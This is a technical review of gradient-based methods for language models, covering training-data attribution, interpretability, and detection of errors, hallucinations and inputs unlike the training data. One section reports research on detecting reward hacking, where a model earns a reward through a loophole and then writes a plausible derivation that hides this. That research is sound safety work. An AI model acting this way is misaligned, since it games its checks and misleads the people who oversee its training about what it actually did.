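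*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) credits Koh and Liang (2017) with adapting influence functions to deep learning, and Grosse and colleagues (2023) with first applying them to large language models. The Hessian of such a model is far too large to invert, so Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which refines an approximation called K-FAC. K-FAC keeps the two-factor form, correcting the similarity of the inputs with one small matrix and the similarity of the error signals with another. They found that surface features of the text, rather than its meaning, drove most of the scores.

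The theory also assumes that the network has been trained to a minimum of the loss, which is rare for large networks. As in the firing squad problem, removing one of two identical examples may change nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal, because the other can have the same effect.

### Do the predictions survive retraining?

The most direct way to test a prediction of how training data affects a model is to remove some of the data, retrain, and compare the actual loss with the predicted one. Researchers usually do this for many random subsets and calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the losses perfectly, while 0 is no better than chance.

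In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the whole training run as one long computation and run a backward pass through it, from the final loss to a multiplier on each training example, so they don't need to approximate the Hessian. When they removed 1% of the data, the LDS was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a language model. Older methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma 2B. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line approximation holds only for small changes. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and retraining must start from the same weights and use the data in the same order.

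MAGIC's scores are harder to compute accurately over longer training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on problems that combined operations in a new order. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in MAGIC's backward pass grew until nearly half of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of these numbers kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, indistinguishable from chance. Over windows of 100 steps, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99.

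In the same tests, the plain dot product at a single checkpoint scored close to zero. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.978 that Pruthi and colleagues found, because they measured the immediate effect of each step, while removing data also changes every later step.

Even accurate scores describe only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same pieces of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of the data as in the full dataset. They were equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so the scores alone didn't show whether either type helped overall. Deleting all the data of one type did show this. Without worked examples, the model solved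 none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Without the simple facts, it solved 126.

### Finding the source of a fact or a rule

Users of these methods often want to find the texts that taught a model something. To test whether the methods can do this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The first model's training data included sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and the second's left them out. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential.

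The best methods did well on phrases such as "there are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the target pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, and for facts it was at most 35%. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three gradient methods. BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found the reflexive sentences perfectly without using the model.

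Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts, about two-thirds of the top sentences from the K-FAC method mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. These sentences don't state the fact, but they may have made the model more likely to answer "Paris" in general.

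Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identify the error signal as another cause of failure. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. TRAK, a popular method, retrieved a share of about 0.9 of the right documents when each fact had one document, but below 0.1 when each had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

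Once a model has learned a fact, it gives the word that conveys it a probability p close to one, so that word contributes almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues replace the loss −log p with −log(p/(1 − p)), which divides the gradient by 1 − p, so confidently predicted words still contribute. They also average over only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant words don't dilute the score. In one setting, these two changes raised the share of documents retrieved by the plain dot product from 0.01 to 1.00.

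To check the new loss on an older benchmark of real facts, they removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found documents that mattered more.

| Method | Fall in accuracy, usual loss | Fall in accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 7% | 23% (with token selection) |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% (with token selection) |

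This is good evidence that the selected documents, as a group, supported the model's answers, but it doesn't show that any one of them was necessary.

### Reading concepts from weight gradients

Influence scores compare one gradient with another. *Backward Lens* interprets a single update by translating its vectors into tokens. A third approach looks for a concept in the weights that many gradients change.

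*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a 2023 blog post, describes an early attempt to use gradients to find what language models learn from their training examples. The models had three layers and 12.2 million parameters. The researchers recorded each example's gradient at every training step, which took 882 gigabytes of storage. For the largest weight changes, they looked for words that were unusually common in the texts that caused them. They then switched off the neurons those weights belonged to and checked whether the model's predictions of the same words changed.

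Texts containing "war" often caused large changes to one neuron's weights. Among cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, off, or both, switching it off changed the prediction 56% of the time. When the prediction changed, the model usually predicted "war" only with the neuron off, so the neuron seems to have suppressed the word. The researchers couldn't find this neuron from its activations on "war". But predictions of "brigade" changed just as often, even though the gradients had not linked that word to the neuron.

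The method picked out 46 neurons and linked 23 of them to particular words, some only weakly. All 23 were in the last layer. The method failed for earlier layers and for attention heads, possibly because these build features that don't correspond to single words.

GRADIEND learns the relevant direction instead of examining weights one at a time. An encoder compresses a gradient g to a single number between −1 and 1,

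h = tanh(a·g + b)

and a decoder turns that number into a weight change, hv + c. Training sets the vectors a, v and c and the number b. Adding the decoded change to the model tests whether the direction affects its behaviour.

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) uses GRADIEND to study the German words for "the". The right word depends on gender and case, but the same word can serve several combinations. For example, "der" marks both a masculine subject and a feminine possessor. If a model applies a separate rule to each combination, it should be possible to change one use of "der" without affecting the other.

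For each masked article, they computed one gradient with the correct article as the target and one with a substitute, such as "die" for "der". The encoder received the substitute's gradient, because the one for the correct article was often too small to be useful. The decoder learned to reproduce the difference between the two gradients. It had to produce no change for all other combinations of gender and case.

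In two German models that read text in both directions, h had a correlation above 0.9 with the intended labels. In three of the other four models, the correlation was between about 0.5 and 0.73. The decoded changes usually moved probabilities by less than one percentage point, because the researchers required each model to keep at least 99% of its general language performance. The changes also affected other uses of the same word. In GermanBERT, a change meant to replace the feminine possessive "der" with "die" raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 points in that use, but also by 0.66 points where "der" marked a masculine subject.

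The researchers then compared the 1,000 weights that each direction changed most. Among directions for the same pair of articles, the largest overlap averaged 75 to 90% across models, compared with 39% in a control group with different articles. They conclude that the models don't rely purely on grammatical rules and have at least partly memorised which article goes with which context.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. The error signals at the logits are p − y for the correct article and p − y′ for the substitute, so their difference, y′ − y, depends only on the two articles, not on gender or case. Every swap of "der" for "die" therefore starts from the same difference, and the weight gradients would probably overlap even in a model that followed the rules. Some of the spread to other uses of "der" could have the same cause. The control group doesn't rule this out, because its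 directions involve different articles and so start from different error signals.

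## Can gradients show that an answer is wrong or obtained by cheating?

Someone who wants to know whether a model's answer is wrong usually doesn't have the correct answer, so they can't compute the loss that training would use. To detect errors with gradients, researchers have to choose another target. Most of their detectors follow the same recipe:

1. Choose a target, such as the model's own answer or a fixed phrase, and compute the loss on it.
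2. Run the backward pass and keep the gradient for some of the weights.
3. Compress the gradient, which can have billions of entries, into far fewer numbers.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, or sort the examples into clusters and label the clusters.

The target determines what the gradient measures. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the first. The table shows its error signal at the logits, p − y, for three targets.

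| Target | Confident model, p = (0.99, 0.01) | Unsure model, p = (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | (−0.01, 0.01) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Equal probabilities | (0.49, −0.49) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| The other answer | (0.99, −0.99) | (0.6, −0.6) |

When the model is confident, the error signal is small with the first target and large with the second. Neither target depends on which answer is true. If the model is wrong, only the last row measures its error, and choosing that row requires knowing the correct answer. Without the correct answer, a detector can work only if wrong answers differ from right ones in some other way in the model's activations or probabilities.

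### Probing with a fixed reply

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) adds a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to each question and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply, rather than on the model's own answer, for the second matrix of every feed-forward layer. To build references, it groups a set of questions by whether the model answered correctly, incorrectly or not at all, and averages the gradients in each group. For a new question, it computes the cosine similarity between the question's gradient and each reference at every layer, and a small transformer classifies these similarities.

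The gradient depends only on the question and the fixed reply, so the detector would give the same result for a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It estimates whether the model is likely to answer that question correctly.

The tests used four sets of questions and eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the detector classified 71 to 78% of them correctly. It was 94 to 99% accurate at predicting whether the model would answer at all. This is less surprising, because refusals often begin with words like "Unfortunately". The model's probability for such a word might predict a refusal just as well, but the paper compares its method with simpler ones only for detecting incorrect answers.

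The abstract also states that the last five layers "concentrate over 97% of the discriminative gradient signal", but the paper's own layer tests contradict this. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy on trivia questions was 76.2% with all layers, 75.1% with the last five and 74.0% with the first five. Across the eleven models, the last five layers kept 98 to 99% of the full accuracy, and the first five kept about 97%. Even after subtracting the 50% expected from guessing, the first five kept more than 90% of the remaining accuracy. The useful signal is therefore spread through the network, as Kamat and colleagues write elsewhere. One likely reason is that the error signals in early layers also depend on the later ones.

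### Scoring the model's own answer

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use the model's own answer as the target. They count the loss only on the named entity, such as "Christopher Nolan" in an answer about who directed a film. They compute the last block's gradient twice, once normally (g) and once after adding random noise to the question's embeddings (g′). The score is

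‖g‖ (1 − cos(g, g′))

and a high score suggests an error. The idea is that a model learns real facts from many contexts, so the loss around them is flat and a small disturbance hardly changes the gradient. Memorised errors have less support, so the loss around them should curve sharply.

For the main test, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed in meaning, whether right or wrong. The AUC on these questions was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

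The score could still partly reflect confidence, because the length of g depends on confidence and a model can give five matching answers without being certain. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.8 will produce it five times in a row about a third of the time. But confidence alone is unlikely to explain the result, because detection was much worse when Liew and colleagues used the gradient of the output matrix, which contains p − y directly. On one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.69–0.77 to 0.46–0.55.

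The paper's mathematical argument doesn't explain it either. It assumes that the loss on the model's answer is at a minimum, where g is zero, but then the score would be zero for every answer. Direct measurements of curvature are better evidence. Curvature had a correlation of 0.855 with the score and was on average 2.5 times as large for consistent errors as for facts. But the researchers expect rare true facts to have high curvature too, so the method may flag them as errors.

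### Detecting reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The model's written reasoning may hide this. For example, a model may take the answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a plausible derivation.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, propose a detector called GRIFT. Its target is the model's whole response, including the reasoning:

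1. Select the five layers where activations change most from one layer to the next.
2. Attach LoRA adapters to these layers and compute the gradient of the loss on the response for the adapters only.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length one.
4. Divide the responses into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre.
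5. Have a strong language model judge the 16 responses closest to each centre, and label the cluster with more genuine solutions as genuine.

Selecting layers made the method faster and more accurate. On logic questions, attaching adapters to every layer instead of only the selected ones lowered the score from 0.77–0.83 to 0.69–0.79. The larger gradient includes the selected layers' gradients, so the clustering must have been less effective on it.

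In the maths and coding tasks, the researchers identified hacks by hiding the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, then replacing it with a wrong one. They counted a response as genuine if the model succeeded both times, and as a hack if it succeeded only with the correct hint. The logic questions were multiple-choice and had no hint, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound. For these questions, a "hack" is a correct choice with faulty reasoning, which may just be a lucky guess.

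One detector in the comparison was a language model that reads the response and looks for signs of hacking. Another, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and makes the model answer, because a model that exploits a loophole should need less of its reasoning to earn the reward. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of relevant cases that a detector finds.

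| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Code | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Maths, early in training | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

The text monitor had 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for code, while GRIFT used the stronger GPT-5.3 to label its clusters. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify whether they measure the detection of hacks or of genuine solutions. At step 300 of the coding run, about 81% of responses were hacks. Labeling every response a hack would therefore score 0.90 on detecting hacks and zero on detecting genuine solutions. The clusters' contents are clearer evidence. At step 300, 56% of the responses in the "genuine" cluster passed the swapped-hint test, compared with 9% in the other.

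GRIFT fails when almost all responses are hacks. At step 20 of the maths run, hacks made up 92% of responses and the F1 score fell to 0.16. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it splits the hacks across two clusters instead of isolating the few genuine solutions. The labelled examples did little to reveal this failure. The judge rated 31% of the examples from the "hacking" cluster as genuine, but only 4.5% of that cluster passed the swapped-hint test. Wang and colleagues argue that detection matters most earlier in training, when developers can still intervene.

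They also tested whether GRIFT could reduce hacking. They stopped training before hacking took over, sampled responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on a selection of them. For maths and code, the table shows how often the model solved a problem without relying on the hint. For logic, it shows ordinary test accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
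| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

This result doesn't depend on how the researchers defined F1, and it shows that the labels were accurate enough to be useful. Training without any loopholes was still much better, at 48.4% for maths and 36.5% for code. They filtered the data only once, so the test doesn't show whether repeated filtering would favour hacks that GRIFT misses.

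### Do gradients add anything to activations and probabilities?

A gradient adds no information for someone who has the input, the target and the weights, but it could make existing information easier to use. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes four places to look for a language model's uncertainty: the updates that each component adds to the residual stream, the resulting activations, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each depends on the one before, so information can only be lost along the way. In one of the paper's examples, all the sampled answers to a maths question give the same wrong result, although the activation lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. A gradient method that beats confidence scores may therefore be using information that is already in the activations. The method must also beat methods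 that use those activations directly to show that the gradient itself helps.

For one well-known method, simple algebra answers the question. GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a cat given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its target is equal probabilities for all C classes, and its score is the sum of the absolute values in the last layer's weight gradient. If h is the activation that enters this layer, the product formula gives

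Σⱼₖ |hⱼ(pₖ − 1/C)| = (Σⱼ |hⱼ|)(Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|)

So the score is the size of the activation multiplied by how far the probabilities are from uniform. A forward pass is enough to calculate both.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested these factors separately for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. On small images, the probability factor alone had an average AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm and 0.926 for the best of the other gradient scores. On ImageNet, the same factor scored 0.816 and GradNorm 0.864, so the size of the activation helped. But multiplying that size by a different function of the logits raised the AUC to 0.879, again without a backward pass. Using gradients from the whole network instead of the last layer lowered GradNorm's score on small images to 0.892. Igoe and colleagues conclude that everything these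 methods use from gradients is easier to get in other ways, although gradients might still contain other useful information.

Gradients from earlier layers don't reduce to two factors, so the question has to be answered by experiment for those layers. On trivia questions, Grad Detect was 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained on the last layer's activations. But that classifier was a weak baseline. Contrary to the paper's text, it did worse on all eleven models than using the highest token probability, which takes no training. It also used only one layer, while Grad Detect used all of them. Grad Detect beat semantic entropy, the best of the other methods, by 3 to 6 points according to the paper's table, not the 10 to 12 given in the text.

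GRIFT offers a fairer comparison because the researchers also clustered the activations of the same five layers and labelled those clusters the same way. The table gives F1 scores on the maths task.

| Training step | Gradients | Activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Gradients did better than activations by 6 to 12 points until the method stopped working. This is the best evidence here that hacking is easier to detect from gradients than from activations, but it comes from a single task. The comparison also used clustering, and a well-trained classifier might extract more from the activations. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations, but it scored only about 0.5. Clustering the same activations with only 32 labelled examples did better until step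 20, so the classifier was probably a poor test of what information they contain.

Gradients can also supplement activations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier error detector that trains a classifier on both. *No Train, all Gain* (Simoncini, Gidaris and colleagues, 2024) combines a frozen network's output vector with compressed gradients from losses that need no labels, then classifies each example by the labels of its nearest neighbours. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, adding the gradients raised average accuracy over 11 image datasets from 59.2% to 63.6%. With a larger pretraining set, the gain was smaller, from 66.4% to 69.3%.

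The gains depended on the target here too. With equal probabilities as the only target, average accuracy on images changed by between −0.5 and +1.6 points across seven networks. Adding two losses that compare different parts of an image increased the gains to between 1.8 and 5.6 points. Those losses run the network on dozens of crops and patches, so some of the improvement may come from the extra forward passes. Extra passes can't explain one result on text, where accuracy at sorting customers' banking questions rose from 55.4% to 67.1% with equal probabilities as the target and no extra views. The gradient apparently put information that the frozen model already had into a form that suited the nearest-neighbour method.

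### Length, topic and transfer

A detector can be accurate for the wrong reason if wrong answers or hacks differ from other responses in some simpler way, such as length. Response length doesn't seem to explain GRIFT's results. In the maths task, hacks averaged 299 words and genuine solutions 288 at step 5, but genuine solutions were longer on average at step 10. The gradients also had similar magnitudes, and GRIFT removes any difference in magnitude by rescaling them.

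Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the clusters. The swapped-hint test counts a response as genuine only if the model can also solve the problem with a wrong hint, so the hacks are mostly on problems that the model finds hard, and the clusters might separate hard problems from easy ones. The low scores for text embeddings suggest that wording alone can't explain the clusters, but a problem's wording may not show how hard it is for a particular model. Comparing genuine and hacked responses to the same problem would help distinguish hacking from difficulty. Grad Detect has a similar weakness. Its gradients depend only on the question, so it may learn which topics a model tends to get wrong.

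A detector that relies on such patterns may fail on new data. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested this for detectors that use activations, attention and token probabilities. (One feature, called a "probability gradient", is only the change in confidence from one token to the next.) They trained detectors on answers to English questions, tested them on answers to Arabic translations of those questions, and then did the reverse. The table shows the AUC for three of the six models.

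| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Silma | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For Phi-4-mini, changing the language made almost no difference. For Silma, a detector that worked well in one language did worse than chance in the other, even though the topics were the same. This happened in both directions. The researchers also rescaled the features separately for each language, which should have made transfer easier.

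Detectors sometimes scored higher when trained on different questions in the same language. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on the translated questions scored 0.72 on a different set of Arabic questions, while one trained on that set scored 0.57. Alansari and colleagues attribute such gains to cleaner training examples. Good accuracy on one dataset therefore doesn't show whether a detector will do better or worse on another.

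Gradient-based detectors need the same kind of test. Kamat and colleagues take similar accuracy on four sets of questions as evidence that Grad Detect generalises, but they don't report training it on one set and testing it on another. GRIFT avoids part of the problem by forming new clusters for each task and checkpoint, but someone has to label examples each time. The method by Liew and colleagues has no classifier to train, so it can't learn the topics of a particular dataset. But its users must still choose the score above which an answer counts as wrong, and a score that works for one kind of question may not work for another.
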